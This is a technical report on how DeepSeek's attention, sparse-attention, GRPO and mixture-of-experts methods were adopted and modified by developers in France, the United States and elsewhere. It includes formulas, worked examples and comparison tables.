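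There is also a mathematical reason to expect MLA to do well against GQA. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) explains how a method called TransMLA rewrites a GQA model as an MLA model. TransMLA joins the keys and values of all groups into one long vector, which serves as the latent, and uses expansion matrices that copy out the part belonging to each head's group. GQA is therefore a special case of MLA, apart from how position information is handled. An MLA model with the same cache size could learn these copying matrices or better ones, although training may not find them.

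MLA accounts for a large part, but not all, of the gains DeepSeek reported for V2. DeepSeek said V2 had a KV cache 93.3 percent smaller and a maximum generation speed 5.76 times higher than its own 67-billion-weight model of January 2024, which used GQA and had 95 layers. MLA stores 72 percent less per layer than the older model. V2 also had only 60 layers, which brings the reduction to 82 percent, and DeepSeek reached 93.3 percent by storing each number in about 6 bits instead of 16. The speed figure also includes other changes, since V2 uses only 21 billion of its weights for each token.

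### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

With MLA alone, a model still compares each new token with every earlier one. In 2025 DeepSeek added a way to skip most of these comparisons. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) uses a small scoring network, the lightning indexer, to pick out the earlier tokens that matter most, and the main attention then reads only those. The indexer's score for an earlier token *s*, seen from the current token *t*, is

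*I*ₜ,ₛ = Σⱼ *w*ₜ,ⱼ · ReLU(*q*ₜ,ⱼ · *k*ₛ)

where *j* runs over the indexer's heads, the weights *w* depend on the current token, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. *AttentionIndex* (2026) points out that all the indexer's heads share a single key for each token. The model selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. In a text of 131,072 tokens, that is one in 64.

DeepSeek added DSA to a finished model through further training. According to *IndexCache* (2026), the team first trained only the indexer to reproduce the full attention pattern, keeping the rest of the model fixed. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model. DeepSeek also released code for V3.2 to settle details the paper left ambiguous.

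DSA reduces reading and arithmetic but not storage, because a later token may need any stored latent. The indexer must still score every earlier token in every layer. This takes about a tenth of the computation the main attention would need, but the total grows with the square of the text's length. Several developers have since reduced this computation by reusing one layer's selection in other layers.

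DeepSeek substantially changed the design again for V4-Flash, so a developer who adopts the original MLA today is using an earlier version. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that 21 of V4-Flash's layers select 512 entries each, while another 20 read a cache compressed by a factor of 128. In Raschka's catalogue, V4-Flash's cache grows by 6.7 KiB per token, about a tenth as much as V3's.

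### Adopters outside China

Raschka's catalogue and articles include at least five models from outside China whose developers built them with MLA.

| Model | Developer | Release | Weights | Evidence for MLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | December 2025 | 675 billion | Published configuration, as Raschka reads it |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam, India | March 2026 | 105 billion | Raschka's catalogue |
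| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral, France | March 2026 | 119 billion | Raschka's catalogue and NVIDIA's code |
| Instella-MoE | AMD, United States | July 2026 | 16 billion | AMD's own statement |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | October 2026 | 1 trillion | Raschka's catalogue |

Mistral is the most committed adopter. ApX, a website that lists model specifications, gives Large 3 a width of 7,168, 61 layers, 128 heads and a latent of 512 numbers, all the same as in DeepSeek-V3. Mistral seems to have chosen its own sizes for Small 4. Raschka's figure of 22.5 KiB per token over 36 layers works out to 320 numbers per layer, which would fit a latent of 256 and a position key of 64. NVIDIA's training software contains an MLA component written specifically for this family, and NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4* explains how to fine-tune the model with that software.

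Large 4 also uses a modified form of DSA, according to Raschka. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained it from scratch over about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centers. Mistral promotes the model as a foundation for "sovereign AI" that European organizations can own and control. The methods that let it handle long texts efficiently come largely from DeepSeek in Hangzhou, but Mistral could use them without giving DeepSeek any control over the model.

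AMD's Instella-MoE is the only clear American case in the table. Its cache of 28.7 KiB per token corresponds to 544 numbers per layer, 32 fewer than in V3, so AMD probably shortened the position key. AMD's *Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Execution with FarSkip-Collective Models* also tests a method for overlapping communication and computation on the configuration of DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a model of almost the same size as Instella-MoE. The company's research projects also include X-EcoMLA, which converts finished models from standard attention to MLA with some further training. AMD's work is good evidence that American engineers use MLA, but not that MLA has improved a leading American product, because AMD mainly sells chips and licenses Instella-MoE for research only.

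Some other models are harder to count. The American company Fireworks offers a model with MLA, but it made the model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3 and so got MLA with the weights. Motif Technologies in South Korea uses MLA-style compression within a different type of attention. Zyphra, an American company, also performs attention on compressed vectors, but its method keeps the grouped heads of GQA. Without a statement from Zyphra that it started from MLA, the similarity supports only presumed adoption.

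### Whether MLA suits only large models

Raschka reports that colleagues have told him MLA works well only above a certain size. Below about 100 billion weights, they find GQA better, or at least easier to get right. Sarvam's choices fit this view, since it used GQA for its 30-billion-weight model and MLA for its 105-billion-weight model, although it evidently knew how to use both.

Cache size may be a simpler explanation for Sarvam's choice. The smaller model has 19 layers and stores 512 numbers per token in each, which makes a cache of 19 KiB per token. MLA with DeepSeek's sizes would store 576 numbers per layer, making the cache slightly larger. A small model with few key and value heads has little to gain from MLA, even if MLA works well in it.

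DeepSeek's own experiment is evidence against a strict size limit, since MLA did slightly better than standard attention on MMLU in a model with about 16 billion weights. AMD's model is equally small. The rule of thumb from Raschka's colleagues may still be good advice for a team with limited time, because MLA is more complicated to implement and run. But the rule is based on informal experience, and a direct comparison of MLA and GQA at several sizes would be much better evidence.

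### Large American models without MLA

Most of the largest American open-weight models in Raschka's catalogue have kept GQA, including an 816-billion-parameter model in Meta's Muse family, Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab and Trinity Large from Arcee. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also uses GQA, but only in a few layers.

Raschka gives cache sizes of 248 KiB per token for Meta's model, 240 for Trinity and 484 for Inkling, none of which uses MLA, compared with 68.6 for DeepSeek-V3. These figures overstate how fast the three models' caches grow in a long text, because they count every layer. Most of the layers use a sliding window that covers only a fixed number of recent tokens, so their cache stops growing once the text is longer than the window. After that, only the remaining layers, which attend to the whole text, keep adding to the cache.

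| Model | Weights | Layers that read the whole text | Other layers | Cache growth in long texts, KiB per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse model, October 2026 | 816 billion | 16 | 46 sliding-window | 64 |
| Inkling, July 2026 | 975 billion | 11 | 55 sliding-window | about 44 |
| Trinity Large, January 2026 | 400 billion | 15 | 45 sliding-window | 60 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | 550 billion | 12 | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 |
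| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 671 billion | 61 | none | 68.6 |

The growth figures for Meta and Arcee come from dividing Raschka's totals equally among the layers, at 4 KiB each. Inkling's figure is less certain because its total doesn't divide equally, though it is consistent with 8 KiB for each sliding-window layer and 4 KiB for each of the others. Nemotron's Mamba-2 layers replace attention with a running summary of fixed size, so their memory use doesn't grow with the text.

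By this measure, all four American models use less memory per additional token than DeepSeek-V3, even though none of them uses MLA. Saving memory this way may reduce quality. Zhao and colleagues argue that discarding everything outside the window harms a model's reasoning over long texts. The American developers keep some layers that attend to the whole text, which should limit the harm, but measuring by how much would require a controlled comparison.

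These alternatives reduce but do not eliminate the value of MLA to an American developer. If Meta used MLA with DeepSeek's sizes in its 16 full-text layers, their cache would shrink from 64 to 18 KiB per token, saving about 46 GiB for a text of a million tokens. Meta may have judged that the saving did not justify a more complicated design, or found that GQA gave better results. Raschka's general explanation, that MLA is harder to implement and serve, would also apply to Arcee and Thinking Machines. NVIDIA would save very little, because its model has only 12 attention layers and a cache of 12 KiB per token.

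### What remains unknown about closed American models

Companies that serve long texts to very large numbers of users stand to gain the most from a smaller cache. In the United States, these are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do not publish the attention designs of their leading models. DeepSeek published its equations for MLA in May 2024, and all three companies have enough compute to test it at full size. Any of them might use MLA or a variant of its own. They might equally have rejected it in favour of sliding windows or an unpublished method that works better.

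Most of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models use GQA with sliding windows, but this is only weak evidence about the design of the closed Gemini models, which Google runs on its own chips. The documented American adoption of MLA therefore consists mainly of one 16-billion-weight research model. The three largest developers could be saving far more with MLA, but outsiders can't see whether they are.

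## Group relative policy optimization and its adopters

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is DeepSeek's simplified version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the American laboratory OpenAI published in 2017. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024 and released R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO famous, in January 2025. Developers in France and the United States have since adopted GRPO, mostly with corrections that researchers in China and Singapore published.

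### PPO and its second network

Researchers call a model in RL training the policy, because it assigns a probability to every action it could take next. For a language model, each action is a token. After an answer is scored, the training software decides which tokens to make more likely using the advantage, which measures how much better the result was than expected. Without that comparison, if every answer to an easy question earned a reward of 1, training would raise the probability of all of them.

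The software can reuse a batch of answers for several updates, but the policy may then change too much. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited this by comparing the probability of each token *o*ₜ under the current policy with its probability under the policy that wrote the answer:

*ρ*ₜ = *π*(*o*ₜ) / *π*_old(*o*ₜ)

PPO then adjusts the weights to increase the average of

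min( *ρ*ₜ*A*ₜ , clip(*ρ*ₜ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*ₜ )

where *A*ₜ is the advantage and clip replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. Suppose *ε* is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.50. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding increases above 0.60. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops rewarding decreases below 0.40. Taking the minimum ensures that a change in the wrong direction still counts in full.

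Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with *ε* at 0.2, while the average with no limit on the updates was −0.39.

PPO normally trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate the advantage. This value network, or critic, predicts from a partial answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons for removing it in *DeepSeekMath*. The value network is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because a language model usually receives a reward only at the end of its answer, while the value network must predict the reward at every token.

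### How GRPO works

GRPO estimates the expected reward by having the policy answer the same question several times. The policy writes a group of *G* answers, and a program or reward model gives each one a reward *r*ᵢ. The advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Every token in the answer gets this same advantage.

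Suppose the policy answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the first answer's tokens more likely and the other answers' tokens less likely. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

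The full objective puts these advantages into PPO's clipped formula:

*J* = (1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/|*o*ᵢ|) Σₜ [ min( *ρ*ᵢₜ*A*ᵢ , clip(*ρ*ᵢₜ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*ᵢ ) − *β* *D*ᵢₜ ]

Here |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer *i*. The software averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group. The last term keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL. For each token, *D* = *x* − log *x* − 1, where *x* is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. *D* is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. Researchers call the last term the KL penalty because *D* estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *β* sets the penalty's strength.

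GRPO saves the memory that a value network would use, but it needs several answers to each question. It also can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer. If an answer contains a page of correct reasoning followed by an arithmetic mistake, GRPO lowers the probability of the whole answer. It relies on good steps appearing more often in correct answers over many samples.

### What DeepSeek achieved with it

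Shao and colleagues first used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They took about 144,000 questions, sampled 64 answers to each and scored the answers with a learned reward model. The model's score rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also rose from 84.6 to 88.8 percent on CMATH, a Chinese test whose questions were not part of the RL training. Because these figures only compare the same model before and after RL, they show that GRPO works but not that it works better than PPO.

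R1-Zero, also trained with GRPO, made a much more striking gain, rising from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the AIME. In *GRPO++*, Wolfe credits R1 with popularising the training of raw models through RL alone.

Some of what R1-Zero seemed to learn was already present in V3. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave the V3 base model 500 questions from MATH and found that it often stopped to question or check its own work. R1-Zero did so more often, but the answers that included this self-checking were not necessarily more accurate. RL appears to have strengthened a habit the model picked up in pretraining. The improvement on AIME still stands, but the finding suggests that the same training would help a weaker base model less.

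### Length and difficulty bias

Liu and colleagues, who worked at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore, also found two biases in GRPO's objective.

One bias comes from dividing by the length of each answer. In the example above, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If it is 100 tokens long, each token receives a penalty of 0.0058, but if it is 1,000 tokens long, each receives only 0.00058. This encourages the model to make its wrong answers longer. For correct answers the effect is reversed, because short ones get a larger reward per token. DeepSeek had presented R1-Zero's lengthening answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer, but Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may account for part of the growth.

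Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked made the same mistake as DeepSeek, dividing by length, although PPO's original objective doesn't include this division. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text in a batch has the same length and the division is harmless. Shao and colleagues even included it in their formula for PPO.

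The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. The division therefore raises the weight of very easy and very hard questions. Only the rare answer in each of these groups gets a larger advantage than the answers to an evenly split question, though the training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the questions themselves as getting larger advantages. If one answer out of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct answer in an evenly split group, while the other 15 answers get −0.26 each. The sizes of all the advantages add up to 7.7 for the lopsided group and 16 for the even one, so the lopsided question has 48 percent as much weight. Without the division, it would have 23 percent.

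Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. In a test on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, it kept answers from growing without limit and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. The main benefit is therefore cheaper training and shorter answers. The team also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, which solved 43.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems after 27 hours of training on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

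The difficulty bias is less clearly a fault. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) measures it in a simulation with 6,000 questions, each represented by a single adjustable chance of success. Under GRPO, 17 percent of the total update went to questions that the model solved less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the time. GRPO also improved relatively faster than Dr. GRPO on the hardest questions, and by the end of the run the model solved the hardest quarter 99 percent of the time. A developer who wants progress on hard problems might welcome that. However, the simulated questions share no weights, so the result can't show whether practice on one hard problem helps with others.

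### ByteDance's repairs

In March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published a larger set of fixes to GRPO. *DAPO* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored only 30 percent on the 2024 AIME when trained with plain GRPO, while DeepSeek had reached 47 percent with the same model. The team suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details. With its own changes, the team reached 50 percent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

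One problem was that the policy's answers to a question became nearly identical early in training, which left GRPO with little to compare. The team traced this to PPO's upper clipping limit. With *ε* at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the objective stops rewarding the increase. A token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted, because its limit of 1.08 is higher than any probability can be. Unlikely tokens therefore gain probability slowly, and common ones come to dominate. DAPO raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. If a token starting at 0.01 rose to the limit in every round, it would reach about 0.12 after ten rounds, compared with 0.06 under the old limit.

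Another problem was that the model learns nothing from a question when all its answers receive the same reward. As the model improves, it gets more questions right every time, so fewer questions in each batch are useful for training. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full. This requires more answers, but the model reached the same accuracy sooner.

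DAPO also averages the objective over all the tokens in a group, so a long answer is no longer penalised less per token than a short one. Its remaining changes concern answers cut off at the maximum length, which plain GRPO treats as failures even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. The team first excluded these answers from training, and later added a penalty that grows as an answer nears the limit.

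The team added the changes one at a time. The AIME score rose from 30 to 36 when cut-off answers were excluded, to 38 with the higher clipping limit, to 41 with the gradual penalty, to 42 with the token average and to 50 with dynamic sampling. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of one or two points is less than a single problem, even though the team averaged each score over 32 attempts. The effect of a later change may also depend partly on the earlier ones. The overall gain of 20 points is much better evidence than the gain from any single step.

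Even with the GRPO equations and the R1 paper, ByteDance's researchers fell 17 points short of DeepSeek's result on their first attempt. They closed the gap within two months of R1's release. They published their code and 17,000 training questions with their own paper, so later teams, including American ones, could start from a working system.

### Western developers that use GRPO

Mistral had adopted GRPO by June 2025 for Magistral, its first reasoning model. *Magistral* (2025) gives the modified objective and credits earlier work on adapting GRPO, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Mistral still compared answers within a group but removed the KL penalty, because the policy moves far from the reference model anyway and the team could not justify the compute needed to keep a copy of that model. It also averaged the loss over all the tokens in a group, raised the upper clipping limit and dropped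 groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong.

In the United States, the Allen Institute for AI describes a similar combination in its report on Olmo 3, which it released in November 2025. The table compares the versions.

| | Original GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO | Magistral | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | China | Singapore | China | France | United States |
| KL penalty | Yes | No | No | No | No |
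| Division by the group's standard deviation | Yes | No | Yes | No, uses a wider batch | No |
| Averaging | Within each answer, then across answers | Divides by a constant | All tokens together | All tokens together | All tokens together |
| Upper clipping limit | Same distance as lower | Same distance as lower | Raised | Raised | Raised |
| Groups with equal rewards | Kept | Kept | Replaced | Removed | Replaced |

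Both Western developers also took most of their changes from Asian follow-up papers. They kept only one part of GRPO itself, the use of a group's average reward in place of a value network. The clipped ratio comes from OpenAI.

The American company NVIDIA has adopted GRPO in its open-source training library, NeMo-RL. This probably spreads the method further than a single model would, since other developers can run GRPO on NVIDIA's chips without programming it themselves. But the library doesn't show which models its users trained or whether GRPO improved them.

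Small developers use the method too. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes 1,200 steps of Dr. GRPO on a model with 370 million weights, with Mistral Large 3 judging four answers to each prompt. The team averaged over all tokens, as in DAPO, but kept the KL penalty. The model gained just under one percentage point on GSM8K. The training was meant mainly to improve the format of the answers, so this isn't a fair test of GRPO for reasoning, but it does show how cheaply a small team can now try the method.

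OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the RL algorithms behind their leading models. OpenAI had trained o1 before R1 appeared and had long experience with PPO, so it may have had little use for GRPO, but it could also have tested GRPO and adopted parts of it.

### Whether GRPO is still the usual choice

In late 2026, GRPO is still the standard starting point for training models on short problems with checkable answers, though developers seldom use the 2024 formula unchanged. *What Broke & Why*, published in November, describes the main alternatives as GRPO with one or two terms changed. Some of these changes come from other Chinese companies. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, lists Alibaba's GSPO and MiniMax's CISPO alongside GRPO.

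Alibaba designed GSPO with mixture-of-experts models in mind. After an update, such a model may send the same token to different experts than before, so the token's probability can jump for reasons that have little to do with the answer's quality. GSPO therefore uses a single ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. According to Hugging Face's *From GRPO to DAPO and GSPO* (2025), mixture-of-experts models trained with token-by-token ratios had trouble converging stably.

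DeepSeek's GRPO is losing ground in the training of agents, which work through long tasks by using tools and responding to the results. Some attempts at such a task take far longer than others, and GRPO can't compute an advantage until every attempt in the group has finished. The policy may change during the wait, leaving the early attempts out of date. Agents also fill their memory and have to summarise their work, which splits an attempt into several pieces. The Chinese company Z.ai gave this as its reason for dropping group comparisons when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, in a post that *GRPO without the maths* (2026) quotes. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* adds that earlier GLM models had used GRPO and that GLM-5.2 switched to PPO, an older method from OpenAI.

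*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind GLM-5.2. The method trains on each attempt as soon as it is finished, and it brings back the value network, updating it twice for every policy update. It also ignores any token whose probability has moved too far in either direction since the model wrote it. In a test on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, ordinary GRPO raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 80.4 to 84.2 percent before breaking down after about 160 steps. GRPO with the new token rule reached 93.5 percent, and the full method reached 97.3, so most of the improvement on that test came from the token rule, which also works with GRPO. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, GRPO with the new rule scored 27.0 percent and the full method 29.8.

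Other research supports a split between single-turn reasoning and multi-turn agent tasks. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues found PPO more robust than GRPO on tasks with many turns. *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that Z.ai's method depends on a value network that the company has not released. Without that network's extensive pretraining, a light version of the method did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning but better on agent tasks. A developer who wants to leave GRPO therefore has to spend more on a good value network. *Li²SAO* compromises by starting with group comparisons and switching once the value network has learned enough to be useful.

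### What developers could have used instead

Most of GRPO's formula had a published Western alternative. The oldest RL methods of this kind, known as REINFORCE, multiply the change in an answer's log-probability by its reward minus a baseline. In 2019 Wouter Kool, Herke van Hoof and Max Welling, in the Netherlands, described a version that samples several answers and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one:

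*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (1/(*G* − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} *r*ⱼ

This is REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO). Like GRPO, it needs no value network. For the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, it gives an advantage of 1 to the first response and −0.33 to each of the others. GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58, which are the same advantages multiplied by 1.73.

The two methods agree in this way for every group. If *r̄* is the average reward of the whole group, the leave-one-out advantage works out to

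*A*ᵢ = (*G*/(*G* − 1)) (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

GRPO divides *r*ᵢ − *r̄* by the standard deviation instead of multiplying it by *G*/(*G* − 1), as RLOO does. This changes only the overall size of the update within a group, but it produces the difficulty bias between groups. Dr. GRPO removes the division, and Liu and colleagues note that this makes its advantage the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor. The correction brought DeepSeek's estimate back to one that Dutch researchers had published five years before GRPO. Dr. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio, which came from PPO.

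The 2019 work was not about training chatbots, so developers still had to notice that it applied. Researchers at the Canadian company Cohere did, and they published a study of RLOO for language models in February 2024, later in the same month as DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek was therefore only weeks ahead of published Western work in applying the idea to language models.

PPO itself was another substitute for GRPO. Liu and colleagues mention two early projects, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, that used PPO to reproduce R1-Zero's lengthening answers. Their models were far smaller than V3, and small enough to train alongside a second network. A value network similar in size to V3 would have added several hundred billion weights to store and train. Without GRPO's memory saving, a laboratory might not have been able to run the experiment on the largest models, but RLOO offers the same saving.

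DeepSeek's 2024 paper probably saved Western developers little, perhaps a few weeks of work, or a modest amount of computing time for those who would otherwise have stayed with PPO.

### The value of R1's demonstration

R1 showed other developers how much a large model could improve with only checkable answers and enough RL, and the R1 paper explained how to train such a model. The Allen Institute for AI had already used PPO to train a model with checkable rewards in its Tülu 3 project of November 2024. The basic idea was therefore public in the United States before R1, but without evidence that it could improve a model so much.

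The timing also suggests that researchers adopted GRPO more because of the results of DeepSeek's R1 than because of the formula itself. GRPO had been public for almost a year when R1 was released. Dr. GRPO and DAPO followed within about two months, and Magistral within five. Dr. GRPO and DAPO, which both propose fixes to GRPO, start from R1-Zero and try to explain or reproduce it. OpenAI's o1 had already drawn attention to reasoning models, so some of this work might have happened without R1, but OpenAI published no procedure for researchers to test.

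Even so, researchers could also have learned this from Moonshot AI, which described its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week as R1. Moonshot trained it with a different RL algorithm that also used no value network. If DeepSeek had kept R1 secret, Western researchers would still have had a detailed Chinese report to work from, though not open weights of R1's quality.

The demonstration was also more useful with some starting models than with others. Liu and colleagues applied Dr. GRPO to Meta's Llama model with 3 billion weights and saw only a minimal gain. The same model gained much more from Dr. GRPO after further pretraining on mathematical text. Most early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which were already good at mathematics.

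That choice makes some of the attempts look more successful than they were. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent on five mathematics tests when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question. When they added the instructions that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, it scored zero. A team that began with those instructions could report a 38-point gain from RL that only restored what the model could already do.

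R1's demonstration was most useful to developers that had strong base models and plenty of compute but no working method for training reasoning models, such as Mistral and, on a smaller scale, the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI already had o1 and did not need proof that the approach worked, though it may have learned from DeepSeek's account of which rewards to avoid.

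## Methods that crossed the border more than once

Several methods besides GRPO have gone back and forth between the two countries, and each laboratory changed what it received. The mixture of experts has one of the longest such histories. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, contains parts from every stage of that history.

### Mixture of experts

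In a mixture of experts (MoE), a router in each layer chooses the few feed-forward networks, or experts, that process each token. It keeps a learned vector *e*ᵢ for each expert and compares it with the token's vector *h*. In many recent models the score is

*s*ᵢ = sigmoid(*h* · *e*ᵢ)

where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The token goes to the *K* experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. A developer can add experts, and so weights, without adding arithmetic for each token.

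Researchers in the United States and Canada proposed the mixture of experts in 1991. In January 2017, a few months before the transformer, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google made it work at large scale, with thousands of experts between the layers of an LSTM. Google later moved the experts into transformers, where each token used only one or two large experts.

In *DeepSeekMoE*, published in January 2024, DeepSeek split each expert into four smaller ones and used four times as many per token. This gives the router far more choice without changing the amount of computation. Choosing two of 16 experts allows 120 possible selections, while choosing eight of 64 smaller ones allows about 4.4 billion. DeepSeek also set aside some shared experts that process every token, so that the others need not all learn the same common knowledge. *DeepSeekMoE* credits a 2022 Microsoft design as the prototype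 for these shared experts.

Routers in mixture-of-experts models tend to favour a few experts, which then improve faster and attract more tokens. Google added a term to the loss that penalised uneven use, but this term pulls the model's parameters away from the values that best predict text. In August 2024 researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University replaced it with a bias *b*ᵢ for each expert, which is added to the router's score *s*ᵢ. The router selects the experts with the highest *s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ but still weights their outputs by *s*ᵢ alone. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of experts that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of the rest.

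NVIDIA adopted DeepSeek's design in the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which credits Google's 2017 paper for the sparse layers and DeepSeek's for the small and shared experts. The model has two shared experts and 128 routed ones, and each token uses six of the routed experts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, divides the credit the same way.

NVIDIA then changed the method in a design called LatentMoE. Developers usually spread experts over many chips, so each token's vector must travel to every expert it uses. LatentMoE first multiplies the vector by a learned matrix that shortens it. The experts work on the short vector, and a second matrix restores the result to full length. If the first matrix shortens the vector from *d* numbers to *ℓ*, the traffic and the size of each expert both fall by a factor of *d*/*ℓ*. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that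 NVIDIA uses this reduction to multiply both the total number of experts and the number each token uses by about *d*/*ℓ*.

The sizes come from a comparison in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), and the last two rows follow from them.

| | Standard MoE | LatentMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector each expert receives | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Routed experts | 128 | 512 |
| Experts used per token | 6 | 22 |
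| Numbers sent to experts per token | 24,576 | 22,528 |
| Possible selections of experts | 5.4 billion | about 2 × 10³⁸ |

Each expert in the right-hand column is a quarter of the size if its inner layer keeps the same width, so 512 of them take up as much memory as the original 128. The formula would allow 24 experts per token, but NVIDIA used 22, which leaves some computation for the two extra matrices. The design therefore saves little traffic in total, but it lets each token use nearly four times as many experts with the same resources.

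*LatentMoE* (2026), NVIDIA's full account of the method, also draws on Chinese work. It uses Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B as its running example and cites DeepSeek's paper on balancing by bias.

Moonshot calls the version in Kimi K3 Stable LatentMoE, adding one word to NVIDIA's name. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, K3 shortens each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 and sends it to 16 of 896 experts. Two shared experts also process every token, using the full-length vector according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Moonshot's previous large model, Kimi K2, sent full-length vectors to eight experts. Both models therefore send 57,344 numbers per token, but K3 sends them to twice as many experts. This traffic matters a lot at K3's size. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated 192 ways of running K3 and found that communication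 between chips took up 89 percent of the average running time.

"Stable" refers to a problem that the shortening creates. A token on this route passes through several matrix multiplications in a row, which can make the numbers grow out of control. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, describes two remedies, extra normalization steps and an activation function whose output is capped. Moonshot also kept DeepSeek's selection method, since K3's configuration calls it "noaux_tc", the label DeepSeek used in the code for V3.

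In *Kimi K3*, its public description of the model, Moonshot AI reports a gain of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over K2. This figure covers the whole new architecture, so it doesn't show how much the experts contributed.

Latent experts have since appeared in more American models, but their exact source is hard to establish. According to Raschka's catalogue, Meta's 816-billion-weight Muse model, released in October 2026, shortens the vectors for its experts from 8,192 numbers to 4,096 and normalizes each expert's output. Marin, an American open-source project, shortens them from 6,144 to 3,072 and adds two shared experts at full width. Both models halve the vector, as Moonshot did, while NVIDIA cut it to a quarter. Meta's normalization also resembles Moonshot's. But halving is an obvious choice, and anyone who had read NVIDIA's papers could have arrived at either design.

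### The Muon optimizer

Muon is a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training and a possible replacement for AdamW. Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, released it in late 2024 in a code repository and a blog post, without a formal paper.

AdamW treats each weight separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of weights at once. It keeps a running average *M* of recent gradients. Mathematicians can write any matrix as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* hold a set of directions and Σ holds the strength of each. In a gradient, a few directions usually dominate. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 and updates the weights with roughly *UV*ᵀ, so that weak directions also get learned. Computing *U* and *V* exactly would be slow. Jordan's code instead scales the matrix down and repeats the step

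*X* ← *aX* + *b*(*XX*ᵀ)*X* + *c*(*XX*ᵀ)²*X*

five times with fixed numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. This needs only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly.

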